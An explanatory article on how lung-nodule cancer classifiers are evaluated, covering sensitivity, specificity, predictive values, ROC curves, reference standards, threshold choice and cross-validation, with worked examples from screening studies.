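# How lung-nodule classifiers are tested: sensitivity, specificity and cross-validation in computer-aided cancer diagnosis

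## What a lung-nodule classifier does and how its errors are counted

A lung nodule is a small rounded spot in the lung on a CT scan, which uses X-rays to image the body in slices. The Fleischner Society, whose guidelines many chest radiologists follow, sets the upper limit at 30 mm in average diameter. About 30% of chest CT scans show a nodule by chance, according to *Incidental pulmonary findings on CT in daily practice*. A nodule classifier is a program that scores how likely an already located nodule is to be malignant, meaning cancerous. Some classifiers are short formulas that combine a patient's age and smoking history with a few measurements. The newer ones are mostly neural networks, which learn from example scans. A doctor could use the score to help decide whether to leave the nodule alone, scan it again in some months, or take a tissue sample.

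Most nodules are harmless. *Pulmonary nodules* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists temporary inflammation, granulomas (small knots of tissue that an infection leaves behind), hamartomas (benign overgrowths) and lymph nodes inside the lung. An early lung tumour, or a metastasis from a cancer elsewhere, can look much the same. The same paper reports that among 6,406 people without symptoms at the Samsung Medical Center in Korea, 35.0% had nodules and 0.36% had lung cancer. Size is the strongest single clue, with the risk of cancer rising from about 1% for a nodule under 6 mm to 64% for one over 20 mm, according to *Minimally invasive biomarkers for triaging lung nodules*. Nodules between these sizes are the hardest to classify. Doctors call a nodule indeterminate when they cannot tell from its appearance whether it is benign or malignant, and several screening studies use a size range of 5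 to 15 mm.

The National Lung Screening Trial (NLST) randomly assigned 53,454 current and former heavy smokers in the United States to three yearly rounds of either low-dose CT or chest X-rays, and CT cut deaths from lung cancer by 20%. Its scans later became training material for many nodule classifiers. Radiologists in the trial counted a CT scan as positive if it showed a nodule of at least 4 mm without calcium, or some other suspicious abnormality. *Reduced Lung-Cancer Mortality with Low-Dose Computed Tomographic Screening* (National Lung Screening Trial Research Team, 2011) reported 18,146 positive CT scans, of which 649 (3.6%) led to a diagnosis of lung cancer. The team thought that most of the others showed lymph nodes or granulomas, since the spots stayed the same on later scans.

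### What follows a wrong call

If a classifier scores a cancer as benign, the tumour may keep growing until the next examination. In the NLST, 44 people in the CT group had a negative scan and were later diagnosed with lung cancer. Two thirds of those cancers had reached stage IIIB or IV, compared with a fifth of the cancers diagnosed after a positive scan. Delay explains only part of the gap. A third of the 44 were small-cell cancers, which spread early, compared with 8% of those diagnosed after a positive scan, so some of these tumours probably grew too fast for any yearly scan to catch in time. *Baseline results from the Norwegian radiology-led lung cancer screening pilot* reports a clearer case, in which the readers overlooked a cancer on the first scan and the participant had locally advanced disease 11 months later.

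A false alarm usually leads to another scan and months of worry, and occasionally to an invasive procedure. The NLST had complete records for 17,053 positive CT results in people without lung cancer. Of these, 457 led to an invasive procedure: 66 needle biopsies, 227 bronchoscopies (a camera passed down the airway) and 164 operations. Twelve of the 17,053 involved a major complication. Six people without cancer died within 60 days of an invasive procedure, though the trial data do not show whether the procedures caused the deaths.

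Those results come from a trial that ran largely in expert centres. Rendle, Saia and colleagues (2024), in *Rates of Downstream Procedures and Complications Associated With Lung Cancer Screening*, followed 9,266 people through routine screening in five US health systems. Among patients who had an invasive procedure after an abnormal scan, 30.6% had a complication, compared with 17.7% in the NLST. The study's figures come from procedure codes in medical records, which are less precise than a trial's own records, but the gap is wide. Even well-run programmes operate on some healthy people. In a large screening study that the French Institut national du cancer (2025) summarised, 28 of 241 operations (11.6%) removed benign tissue. *Lung Cancer Screening with Low-Dose CT*, a review of two decades of Italian screening, advocates keeping that share below 10%.

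### Finding a nodule and judging it

A detector searches a scan for nodules, while a classifier assesses a nodule that a detector or a radiologist has already found. Many commercial products do both jobs, and vendors may call either one "AI for lung nodules", so it is worth checking which job an accuracy figure refers to. LUNA25, a 2025 public competition for nodule software, lists detection, volume measurement, tracking over time and risk estimation as separate uses, but tests only risk estimation.

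A classifier's sensitivity is measured only on the cancers it receives, so it doesn't count those the detector missed. If a detector finds 90% of cancers and the classifier recognises 88% of those, the two together catch 0.90 × 0.88, or about 79%. The Italian review estimates that screening scans miss up to 15% of the cancers diagnosed in screening programmes. It attributes the misses to several causes, including detection errors, interpretation errors and gaps of more than two years between scans. Better classification could prevent only some of these misses.

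It also matters whether a study counts nodules or people. The Brock model shows how much the two counts can differ. Canadian researchers fitted this formula to screening scans of smokers and former smokers. It estimates the chance of cancer from age, sex, family history, emphysema, the number of other nodules, and the nodule's size, type, location and spiculation (spikes at its edge). According to *Rationale for the Nodule Management Protocol*, British guidelines and the American Lung-RADS reporting system both incorporate the model, though it does not account for nodule growth between scans.

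Its makers developed and tested it on 12,029 nodules in 2,961 people, and 144 of the nodules were malignant. Prevalence, the share that is malignant, was therefore 1.2% by nodule. Du, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Advances in modelling the risk of benign and malignant lung nodules* that prevalence by person was 5.5% in the group used to develop the formula and 3.7% in the group used to test it.

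False alarms accumulate in the same way. If a classifier clears each benign nodule with probability 75% and its errors are independent, a patient with five benign nodules has a 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%, chance of at least one false alarm. Errors within one patient are probably correlated, since the nodules share the same lungs and scanner, so the real figure would be somewhat lower, but still well above the 25% false-alarm rate per nodule. The per-patient rate matters because a single false alarm can lead to a biopsy.

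### One table of 2,000 nodules

Suppose a classifier judges 2,000 nodules, 100 of them malignant. Suppose also that it recognises 88% of the malignant ones and clears 75% of the benign ones, which are the pooled averages in a 2026 meta-analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *AI detects lung cancer nodules well but shows low specificity*. The counts come out like this:

| | Malignant | Benign | Total |
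|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier calls it malignant | 88 | 475 | 563 |
| Classifier calls it benign | 12 | 1,425 | 1,437 |
| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

All the common measures are fractions calculated from these numbers. The last column below gives the results for a classifier that calls every nodule benign.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result | Calling all benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
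| Sensitivity | Share of malignant nodules called malignant | 88 / 100 | 88% | 0% |
| Specificity | Share of benign nodules called benign | 1,425 / 1,900 | 75% | 100% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of "malignant" calls that are right | 88 / 563 | 15.6% | none made |
| Negative predictive value | Share of "benign" calls that are right | 1,425 / 1,437 | 99.2% | 95% |
| Accuracy | Share of all calls that are right | 1,513 / 2,000 | 75.7% | 95% |

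The useless program's accuracy is almost 20 points higher than the useful one's. Accuracy counts both kinds of error together, so when 95% of the nodules are benign, it mostly reflects how often the program labels a nodule benign. An accuracy figure means little unless the prevalence is reported with it. The classifier's negative predictive value of 99.2% is also less impressive given that calling every nodule benign would yield 95%, but the gain is real, since one in 120 of the nodules it clears is a cancer, compared with one in 20 of all the nodules.

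Sensitivity and specificity each use one column of the first table, so they do not change if benign nodules become more or less common, as long as the nodules themselves are of the same kind. Predictive values use both columns, so they do change. Ye and colleagues describe specialist referral clinics where 70% of the patients had lung cancer. With the same 88% sensitivity and 75% specificity, 2,000 nodules at that prevalence would give 1,232 cancers found, 168 missed, 150 false alarms and 450 benign nodules cleared. The positive predictive value rises to 89%, but the negative predictive value drops to 73%, so more than one in four "benign" results would be wrong. A classifier that could help rule out cancer in a screening programme might therefore be dangerous for that purpose in a referral clinic.

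Likelihood ratios measure how much a classifier's result changes the odds of cancer, separately from how common cancer was before the test. The positive likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by the share of benign nodules wrongly called malignant, here 0.88 / 0.25, or about 3.5. The odds of cancer before the test were 100 to 1,900, or 1 to 19. A "malignant" call multiplies them by 3.5, to about 1 to 5.4, which is the 15.6% probability in the table. A "benign" call multiplies the original odds by the negative likelihood ratio, 0.12 / 0.75, or 0.16.

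Writers use "false-positive rate" for two different fractions, the share of positive scans that are false alarms and the share of all scans that are false alarms. For the NLST, *Minimally invasive biomarkers for triaging lung nodules* gives the first, 96.4%, and the National Cancer Institute's *Lung Cancer Screening (PDQ®)* gives the second, 23.3% per screening round. In the 2,000-nodule table, the same fractions are 84% (475 of 563) and 24% (475 of 2,000). Statisticians define the rate as one minus specificity, which divides the false alarms by the benign cases only and comes to 25% in the table.

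Because cancers are scarce, studies estimate sensitivity less precisely than specificity. Rendle and colleagues measured a specificity of 84.4% for routine screening, with a 95% confidence interval of 83.7% to 85.2%. They measured a sensitivity of 92.7% from about 150 cancers, with a wider interval of 88.6% to 96.9%. Many studies include only about 30 cancers, which is too few to reliably distinguish a sensitivity of 85% from one of 95%.

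### Thresholds, the ROC curve and AUC

A classifier gives each nodule a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a nodule counts as malignant. The same classifier's sensitivity and specificity depend on this threshold. Suppose two malignant nodules score 0.9 and 0.4, and three benign ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.7, the classifier catches one of the two cancers and raises no false alarms, so its sensitivity is 50% and its specificity is 100%. With the threshold at 0.3, it catches both cancers but also flags the benign nodule that scored 0.6, so its sensitivity is 100% and its specificity is 67%.

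The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots all such pairs of sensitivity and specificity, with sensitivity on the vertical axis and one minus specificity on the horizontal axis. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the probability that a random malignant nodule scores higher than a random benign one. The example has 2 × 3 = 6 pairs of a malignant and a benign nodule. The cancer at 0.9 scores higher than all three benign nodules and the cancer at 0.4 scores higher than two, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The 2,000 nodules form 190,000 malignant-benign pairs, and an AUC of 0.89 would mean that about 169,000 of them are ranked correctly.

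AUC is convenient because it does not depend on a choice of threshold, but a clinic classifies patients at only one threshold, and the area includes thresholds that no clinic would accept. A single pair of sensitivity and specificity describes only one threshold. Du and colleagues list 93% and 47% for the Mayo model, a formula from the 1990s, and 71.4% and 95.5% for the Brock model. The pairs come from different patients, and the Mayo pair has fewer missed cancers but more false alarms, so they do not show which formula is better.

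AUC also depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. Dividing every score by ten doesn't change the AUC, but a nodule with a 40% risk of cancer is then scored at 4%. The scores are no longer calibrated, since calibration requires that about 10 of every 100 nodules scored at 10% turn out to be cancer. Calibration is very important when a guideline bases decisions on a risk threshold, as the Fleischner Society does in aiming to spare patients follow-up when the risk is below 1%.

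### Where the true answers come from

Calculating any of the figures so far requires knowing which nodules were malignant. Researchers call the source of that knowledge the reference standard, and lung-nodule studies use three kinds.

The most accurate way to classify a nodule is tissue diagnosis, in which a pathologist examines cells from a needle biopsy, a bronchoscopy or an operation. But it is invasive and, as Baltatzis, Bintsi and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Pitfalls of Sample Selection*, not always feasible. Needle biopsy also becomes less accurate as nodules get smaller, according to Ye and colleagues, and a needle that misses the tumour can collect harmless tissue. The larger problem is that doctors take tissue from nodules they already suspect. Du and colleagues, for example, describe a model from Peking University People's Hospital developed on 371 patients who had all undergone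 surgery. The benign nodules in such a group looked suspicious enough to remove, so a specificity measured on them may not hold for the ordinary lymph nodes and scars that are common in screening.

When a nodule is not biopsied, researchers rely on follow-up scans and label it benign if it stays the same, shrinks or vanishes over at least two years. This method can mislabel slow-growing cancers. Radiologists describe growth by the volume-doubling time, which is usually 100 to 400 days for lung cancers. An 8 mm nodule that doubles in volume every 400 days reaches about 12 mm in two years, which is hard to overlook. One that doubles every 1,200 days reaches about 9 mm, and a radiologist measuring it on a screen could take that for no change.

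*Lung Cancer Risk Prediction in Patients with Persistent Pulmonary Nodules* is a retrospective study of 130 patients whose persistent nodules preceded a lung-cancer diagnosis. The median time from persistent nodule to diagnosis was 561.5 days, so a study with one year of follow-up would have counted more than half of these patients as benign cases. Because the study included only people who developed cancer, it doesn't show how often this happens among nodules in general. Growth doesn't prove that a nodule is cancerous either. In one study that the biomarker review cites, 16% of the fast-growing nodules were benign.

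Many data sets, including the Mayo model's, mix the two standards, using tissue for malignant nodules and follow-up for benign ones. The labeling errors are then mostly cancers labeled benign, because follow-up is more likely to miss a cancer than a pathologist is to mistake a benign nodule for one. If a classifier correctly flags such a cancer, the study counts it as a false positive. Missing records have a similar effect. The NLST's count of positive scans without confirmed cancer includes 444 with incomplete follow-up information.

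Radiologists' ratings are the cheapest reference standard, and the only one available for most nodules in LIDC-IDRI, the field's most popular public dataset. Seven academic centres and eight imaging companies assembled its 1,018 CT scans, and four radiologists marked the nodules on each. According to TCIA, the archive that distributes the dataset, the four radiologists first read each scan alone, then reread it with the others' anonymous marks in view, and they did not have to agree.

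The radiologists rated the malignancy of each nodule they marked that was 3 mm or larger on a scale from 1 to 5, and researchers turn these ratings into labels by averaging them or applying a similar rule. Diagnoses from biopsy, surgery or two years of stability exist only for a limited set of the patients. So a classifier with 90% accuracy on LIDC-IDRI agrees with the radiologists' combined opinion 90% of the time. It is marked correct when it repeats their mistakes, so its score on these labels can't show that it judges malignancy better than radiologists do. Baltatzis and colleagues describe great disagreement between observers and call judging malignancy the step that radiologists find hardest in diagnosing lung cancer.

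### Training, validation and test data

Developers build a classifier by adjusting its internal numbers until its scores fit a set of nodules with known answers, called the training data. A neural network may have millions of these numbers and only a few hundred nodules to learn from. It can then fit chance features of the training data as well as real patterns, such as the grain of one hospital's scanner or the fact that a few benign nodules touch a rib. This is called overfitting. In the extreme case, the program memorises the training nodules, scoring 100% on them but doing no better than guessing on new patients. Performance on training data is therefore no evidence of how well a classifier will work in use.

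The usual remedy is to hold some nodules back. Developers use one group, the validation data, to choose a design, decide when to stop training and set the threshold. Another group, the test data, should stay untouched until these choices are final, because choosing is also a kind of fitting. If twenty classifiers that flip coins were each tried on the same 50 validation nodules, half of them malignant, the best would typically score around 63% by luck. On fresh test nodules, it would score about 50%.

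Medical papers often say "validation" where computer scientists say "test", which causes confusion. The Mayo model was developed on data from 419 patients and tested on data from 210 others, a step its makers called validation. Its AUC was 0.833 on the development patients and 0.801 on the test patients. Overfitting would cause a drop in this direction, but the drop is no larger than the statistical uncertainty, and a formula with six inputs has little capacity to memorise individual patients.

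Test data can also become less reliable with repeated use. Once a data set is public, developers can try one design after another on it and publish the one that scores best. The data set has then become validation data, even if the paper calls it test data. LUNA25 deals with this by releasing one set of scans for development and keeping 468 other cases hidden. Teams submit their finished programs, and the organisers rank them on the hidden cases.

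## Theory: why specificity is hard to raise without losing sensitivity

A classifier's scores for benign and malignant nodules overlap. Some cancers score lower than some harmless scars, so no threshold separates the two groups. A clinic that wants to catch more cancers therefore has to accept more false alarms. The number of extra false alarms depends on the size and shape of the overlap, which a simple model can estimate.

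### Two overlapping bell curves

The model treats the benign scores as one normal distribution (bell curve) and the malignant scores as another, further to the right. Hanley and McNeil (1982) observed that the theoretical indices for summarising an ROC curve all rested on this assumption, and *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve* (2004), a review for radiologists, describes it as the most common choice. Raw scores rarely look like bell curves, but the model still works if some rescaling that keeps the scores in order would produce two bell curves, because sensitivity, specificity and AUC depend only on that order.

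In the simplest version both curves have the same width. Put the centre of the benign curve at zero and measure distances in standard deviations. Let d be the distance to the centre of the malignant curve, t the threshold, and Φ(x) the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Then:

- specificity = Φ(t)
- sensitivity = Φ(d − t)
- AUC = Φ(d / √2)

The √2 appears because AUC compares two random scores, and the difference between them varies √2 times as much as either score alone.

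*Performance of a screening-trained DL model for pulmonary nodule malignancy estimation* (Dinnessen, Peeters and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUC of 0.89 for a neural network on nodules of 5 to 15 mm in Dutch hospital patients. In the two-curve model, that AUC puts the benign and malignant curves about 1.73 standard deviations apart. To catch 95% of the cancers, the threshold must lie 1.645 standard deviations below the malignant centre, which is 0.09 above the benign centre. About 54% of the benign curve lies below that threshold, and this is the predicted specificity. The same steps give the other figures in this table.

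| AUC | Distance between curves | Specificity at 88% sensitivity | At 95% sensitivity | At 99% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.19 | 51% | 32% | 13% |
| 0.89 | 1.73 | 71% | 54% | 28% |
| 0.95 | 2.33 | 88% | 75% | 50% |
| 0.98 | 2.90 | 96% | 90% | 72% |

A classifier with 90% specificity at 95% sensitivity would need an AUC of about 0.98. The 88% and 75% in the earlier table of 2,000 nodules correspond to an AUC of about 0.90.

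As sensitivity rises, each additional cancer caught brings more false alarms. With an AUC of 0.89 and 100 cancers among 2,000 nodules, raising sensitivity from 88% to 95% catches seven more cancers and adds about 335 false alarms, or 48 per cancer. Going from 95% to 99% catches four more and adds about 490, or 123 per cancer. By then the threshold is in the thin left tail of the malignant curve but still in the thick middle of the benign one. Prostate testing shows the same pattern. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (2021) cites a study of PSA density, a blood marker divided by the size of the prostate, in which lowering the cutoff raised sensitivity from 98% to 99.6% and cut specificity from 16% to 3%.

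The model fits some real results closely. *Deep Learning Models for Predicting Malignancy Risk in CT-Detected Pulmonary Nodules* (Wulaningsih, Villamaria and colleagues, 2024) pooled 17 studies that had tested neural networks and similar programs on outside data. The individual results ranged from 37% sensitivity with 98% specificity to a sensitivity that rounds to 100% with 28% specificity. Both of these results came from the same program, LCP-CNN, in different patients and at different thresholds. Both lie almost exactly on the model's curve for an AUC of 0.89, which gives 37% sensitivity at 98% specificity and 99% sensitivity at 28% specificity.

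Equal width is an assumption made for convenience, though, and the shape of the curves matters most at high sensitivity. Cancers vary, so their scores may well spread more widely than those of benign nodules. If the malignant curve were 1.5 times as wide as the benign one and the AUC were still 0.89, specificity would be 40% instead of 54% at 95% sensitivity, and 10% instead of 28% at 99% sensitivity.

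### Moving along the curve and raising it

A classifier's specificity can rise because someone raised the threshold, which moves the classifier along its ROC curve and lowers sensitivity, or because the scores separate the groups better, which raises the whole curve. Readers can't tell which happened from a published specificity alone.

Schroeder, Knoernschild and colleagues (2025), in *Performance comparison of four published lung cancer prediction models*, show how misleading this can be. They applied four risk formulas to 1,353 NLST patients with nodules of at least 4 mm, 122 of whom had cancer. With the thresholds from the original publications, the Mayo model flagged every one of the 1,083 patients in the test group, for a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%. The Brock model reached 63% and 84%. On specificity alone, the Brock model looks enormously better. But both had an AUC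 of 0.83. When the team reset the thresholds to aim for 95% sensitivity, using 270 other patients, the Mayo model came out at 93% and 52% in the test group and the Brock model at 92% and 55%. A gap of 84 points in specificity had shrunk to three. (The two-curve model predicts 48% for the Brock model at that sensitivity, so it was slightly pessimistic here.)

A fair comparison therefore fixes either sensitivity or specificity and compares the other. Matching sensitivity makes the most sense when the classifier is meant to rule cancer out, since the clinic has already decided how many missed cancers it will accept. Matching specificity also works. British guidelines call for a more intensive work-up when the Brock model gives a risk above 10%, and at that threshold Dinnessen and colleagues measured a specificity of 92% and a sensitivity of 49%. Their neural network reached the same specificity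 at a threshold of 17% and caught 57% of the cancers, or four more of the 49. If they had used 10% for both, the network would have looked more sensitive and less specific, and the comparison would not have shown which model was better.

Two classifiers with the same AUC can have different specificity at the same sensitivity. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve* shows two ROC curves that have the same area but cross, so one test is better at high sensitivity and the other at high specificity. It suggests comparing the tests at one false-positive rate, or measuring the area under only the relevant part of the curve. LUNA25 ranks its entries by the full AUC. Its organisers also compare sensitivity and specificity at clinically relevant thresholds, but these comparisons do not affect the ranking, so the winner may not be the best program at 95% sensitivity.

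### Where the overlap comes from

Much of the information in a score comes from the nodule's size. In the Dutch data, the median benign nodule measured 6.4 mm and the median malignant one 11.4 mm. The Brock model's scores had a rank correlation with size of 0.88, where 1 would mean they ordered the nodules exactly by size. The neural network's correlation was 0.52. Size is a good clue on average, but ranking by size alone puts a 6 mm cancer below a 12 mm scar, and both classifiers are less accurate on test sets in which benign and malignant nodules have similar sizes.

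Small cancers also have few other features that distinguish them from benign nodules. On a typical chest CT, a 6 mm nodule is eight or nine pixels across, and it may not yet have grown the spikes (spiculation) that radiologists associate with cancer. *Lung Cancer Risk Prediction in Patients with Persistent Pulmonary Nodules* is a retrospective study of 130 patients whose persistent nodules preceded a lung-cancer diagnosis. The Brock model gave 51 of them a risk below 10%. Half of these low-scoring nodules were under 10 mm, compared with 4% of the others, and 73% had no spiculation, compared with 24%. Such cancers form the left tail of the malignant curve and almost entirely determine the specificity at 95% or 99% sensitivity.

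Some benign nodules look like cancer. When Schroeder and colleagues sorted the NLST nodules by size and type with the Lung-RADS criteria, 112 fell into category 4B, the most suspicious they could assign. Seventy of these were benign, but three of the four formulas rated all 112 as high risk. Dinnessen and colleagues suggest that a large nodule in an ordinary hospital patient is often an infection, while one of the same size in a heavy smoker at screening is more likely to be cancer.

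Errors in the reference standard make benign and malignant nodules appear to overlap more than they do. Suppose a classifier truly has 90% specificity at 95% sensitivity, but 5% of the nodules labelled malignant are ordinary benign ones. To reach 95% sensitivity on these labels, the threshold has to drop far enough to flag some of the mislabelled nodules, and the measured specificity falls to about 76%. The effect is smaller if the mislabelled nodules look suspicious, as they probably would. Such errors are most likely where radiologists' ratings are the only standard, which *The Potential Role of Artificial Intelligence in Lung Cancer Screening* (2022) notes was the case for several neural networks.

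Better software can reduce the overlap by using texture and shape that a formula leaves out. But if a scar and an early cancer produce the same image, no program can tell them apart without other information. An earlier scan shows whether the nodule has grown. The Herder model adds the nodule's uptake of a radioactive sugar on a PET scan, and Ye and colleagues report that it reached an AUC of 0.88 in 106 patients. Cancer was fairly common in that group, and PET scans are normally reserved for nodules already under investigation.

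### Which error to limit first

Because the scores of benign and malignant nodules overlap, choosing a cutoff means deciding which mistakes are worse. McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975), in *Primer on certain elements of medical decision making*, proposed setting a test's cutoff by its health consequences, its financial costs, or how much information the result provides. For lung nodules, a missed cancer does far more harm than most false alarms. Wulaningsih and colleagues cite five-year survival in the United States of 73% for stage I lung cancer and 9–13% for stages IIIB and IV. Part of this gap arises because survival is counted from diagnosis, so finding a cancer earlier lengthens measured survival even if the patient lives no longer, but a missed cancer can clearly lead to death. Schroeder and colleagues cite studies in which 83–87% of patients reported anxiety about benign nodules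 that needed follow-up scans, and the distress eased once doctors had confirmed that the nodule was harmless.

Decision theory turns this judgement into a threshold. Suppose a clinic considers one missed cancer as bad as k false alarms. Lowering the threshold a little is worthwhile as long as the newly flagged nodules include at least one cancer for every k benign ones. With an AUC of 0.89 and a prevalence of 5%, the two-curve model gives these results:

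| One missed cancer is as bad as | Best sensitivity | Best specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 false alarms | 69% | 89% |
| 50 false alarms | 92% | 62% |
| 200 false alarms | 99% | 31% |

Choosing a sensitivity of 95% or more implies that one missed cancer is roughly as bad as 100 false alarms. That may be reasonable if a false alarm leads to another low-dose scan in three months, but it is harder to defend if it leads to a needle biopsy of the lung.

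*Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve* recommends high sensitivity when screening a high-risk group for a serious disease, and high specificity when the disease is rare and the follow-up is risky. Lung screening fits both descriptions. One way to meet both needs is to use two thresholds. Some of the studies that Wulaningsih and colleagues pooled ruled cancer out below a score of 0.05 and ruled it in above 0.65, leaving the nodules in between for further scans. The lower threshold is meant to give high sensitivity and the upper one high specificity, so each can be set according to the harm a wrong decision would do.

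### The same classifier in a biopsy clinic

In the earlier table of 2,000 nodules, 5% were malignant. A biopsy clinic sees a higher proportion because other doctors have already filtered out the harmless-looking nodules. Suppose half of its nodules are malignant, with sensitivity still 88% and specificity still 75%.

| | 5% malignant | 50% malignant |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers caught | 88 | 880 |
| Cancers missed | 12 | 120 |
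| False alarms | 475 | 250 |
| Benign nodules cleared | 1,425 | 750 |
| Positive predictive value | 15.6% | 77.9% |
| Negative predictive value | 99.2% | 86.2% |

The higher prevalence makes "malignant" results more reliable and "benign" ones less so, as in the referral clinics described earlier. About one in seven nodules classified as benign is a cancer, so few doctors would cancel a biopsy because of a "benign" result.

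The meaning of a score also depends on prevalence. Dinnessen and colleagues tested a network trained on NLST nodules, 7.8% of which were malignant. When they simulated a hospital population in which 1.1% were malignant, only about 5% of the nodules that scored around 25% were cancer. The difference in prevalence alone could explain most of this gap. A risk of 25% means odds of 1 to 3, and adjusting those odds from a prevalence of 7.8% to 1.1% gives about 1 to 23, or 4%. This calculation assumes that the network's scores reflected the mix of nodules in its training data.

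The table holds sensitivity and specificity fixed, but they also change between patient populations. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that a test developed where the disease is common typically loses sensitivity and gains specificity where it is rarer. This happens because, where a disease is common, people who have it tend to have more obvious disease, and people who don't have it tend to have more suspicious findings.

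In the two-curve model, both curves lie further to the right in the biopsy clinic, because its cancers are larger and its benign nodules looked worrying enough to refer. If both curves shift by half a standard deviation and the threshold stays where it was, sensitivity rises from 88% to 95%, specificity falls from 75% to 57%, and the AUC does not change. The clinic would miss 47 cancers instead of 120 and raise 431 false alarms instead of 250, giving a positive predictive value of 69% and a negative predictive value of 92%. The predictive values in the table are therefore only a first estimate for a new population.

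The pooled results for neural networks and related programs show a similar shift. Wulaningsih and colleagues found a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% for nodules that doctors found by chance, compared with 84% for both measures for nodules from screening, where cancer was usually rarer. The evidence is fairly weak because the confidence intervals overlap and the studies used different thresholds. The team also found no clear effect when they split the data sets at 20% prevalence.

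### Claims of 100% sensitivity

Developers like to report how many benign nodules a classifier clears "at 100% sensitivity". Often they set the threshold just below the lowest-scoring cancer in the test set, which guarantees 100% sensitivity on that set.

In a small study, a slight change in threshold can noticeably change the measured sensitivity. *Potential added value of an AI software with prediction of malignancy* (2023) applied the Brock model with a threshold of 5% to 81 nodules, of which 11 were confirmed cancers. The model detected 10 of the 11, a sensitivity of 90.9% with a confidence interval of 59% to 100%. The cancer it missed had a score of 4.98%, so a threshold of 4.9% would have given a sensitivity of 100% on the same patients.

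Choosing the threshold that best balances sensitivity and specificity on the test cases causes a milder version of the problem. Leeflang, Moons and colleagues (2008), in *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection*, warned that such thresholds can make a test look more accurate than it is. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (2024) measured the effect by repeatedly drawing samples from a large collection of patients. Choosing the best cutoff within each sample overstated sensitivity by an average of 6.4 percentage points in samples of 100 people and 1.8 points in samples of 1,000. With a cutoff fixed in advance, the average bias disappeared. The size of the error may differ for nodules, but the mechanism is the same.

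Choosing the threshold on separate patients removes the bias but doesn't guarantee the target sensitivity in new patients. Schroeder and colleagues set their thresholds on a group with only 23 cancers. When they aimed for 90% sensitivity, the Brock model reached 70% in the test group and the Mayo model reached 79%. A few low-scoring cancers determine where such a threshold falls, so it depends on which cancers happened to be in the sample.

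A classifier that misses no cancers in a test may still miss some in practice, even if its threshold was fixed in advance. If a classifier misses a share q of all cancers, the chance that it misses none of n independent cancers is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives approximately 3/n, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who reported no complications in a series of operations. According to *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000), the rule agrees with the exact calculation to the nearest percentage point when n is above 30. Zero misses among 30 cancers are therefore compatible with a true miss rate of 10%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 cancers with no misses.

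The same limit applies when the threshold lies just below the lowest-scoring cancer in the test, if the test cancers are typical of future ones. The chance that the next cancer scores lower than all n test cancers is then 1/(n + 1), or about 3% with 30 cancers.

*External test of a deep learning algorithm for pulmonary nodule malignancy* (2025) reported results on scans from three European screening trials. Among nodules of 5 to 15 mm, a neural network classified 68.1% of the benign ones as low risk at 100% sensitivity, compared with 47.4% for the Brock model. The 100% sensitivity applies only to cancers diagnosed within one year. The data set had 129 malignant nodules from the whole screening period, so at most 129 were diagnosed within one year, and the 3/n rule gives an upper 95% confidence limit of at least 2.3% for the miss rate.

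The network's AUC was 0.95 for cancers diagnosed within a year and 0.90 for all cancers diagnosed during screening. At a specificity of 68%, the two-curve model gives a sensitivity of about 97% for the first group and 91% for the second. The model is idealised, but these estimates are probably closer to what a clinic should expect than 100%. The lead researcher, Noa Antonissen, said in a Radiological Society of North America press release that the software needed prospective validation before it could guide practice.

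Tests of LCP-CNN at similar sensitivities cleared far fewer nodules. The test whose sensitivity rounds to 100%, based on 234 malignant nodules, had a specificity of 28%. *Lung cancer prediction by Deep Learning to identify benign lung nodules* (2021) reported a sensitivity of 99%, with cancer ruled out in about 20% of patients with nodules of 5 to 15 mm. The patients and programs differ, so part of the gap between these results and 68% may be real progress. But a study that counts only cancers diagnosed within a year leaves out many of the slow-growing ones that are hardest to recognise, and that alone would let it set a higher threshold at the same sensitivity.

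## Theory: what 10-fold cross-validation measures

Cancers are scarce in nodule data, and a separate test set leaves fewer of them for training. A developer with 100 cancers among 1,000 nodules who sets aside a fifth of the data trains on 80 cancers and measures sensitivity on 20. Ten-fold cross-validation uses every nodule for both training and testing. The developer splits the data into ten parts, called folds, trains a model on nine of them, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until each fold has been the test fold once. Every nodule then has a score from a model that did not train on it. The developer usually then discards the ten models and trains an eleventh on all the data, which is the one doctors would use.

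### Ten rounds with 1,000 nodules

Suppose the 1,000 nodules come from 600 patients. The developer assigns patients, not nodules, to the folds, about 60 to each. Nodules in one patient tend to resemble each other, so training on one gives the model information about the others. The same is true of the slices and rotated copies that developers often make from a single nodule.

The developer also balances (stratifies) the folds so that each holds about 10 of the 100 cancers. Random assignment would typically leave one fold with five or six cancers and another with 14 or 15. Keeping all of a patient's nodules in the same fold makes exact balance slightly harder. In *Certified, Not Explained*, Parveen and Zia (2026) split 764 LIDC-IDRI nodules from 348 patients into five stratified, patient-level folds, which held between 133 and 162 nodules each.

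Preprocessing steps that learn nothing from the data, such as resampling every scan to the same voxel size or clipping its brightness to a fixed range, can safely happen before the split. Other steps do learn from the data, such as choosing the 20 most useful of 500 texture measurements, rescaling a measurement by its average, or filling in a missing smoking history with the most common answer. The developer has to fit these again in each round on the nine training folds, then apply them unchanged to the tenth. In *Radiomics in Medical Imaging*, a survey of methods that turn medical images into large sets of measurements, Neha and Shukla (2026) warn that using the full data set to select measurements before the split makes the results too optimistic.

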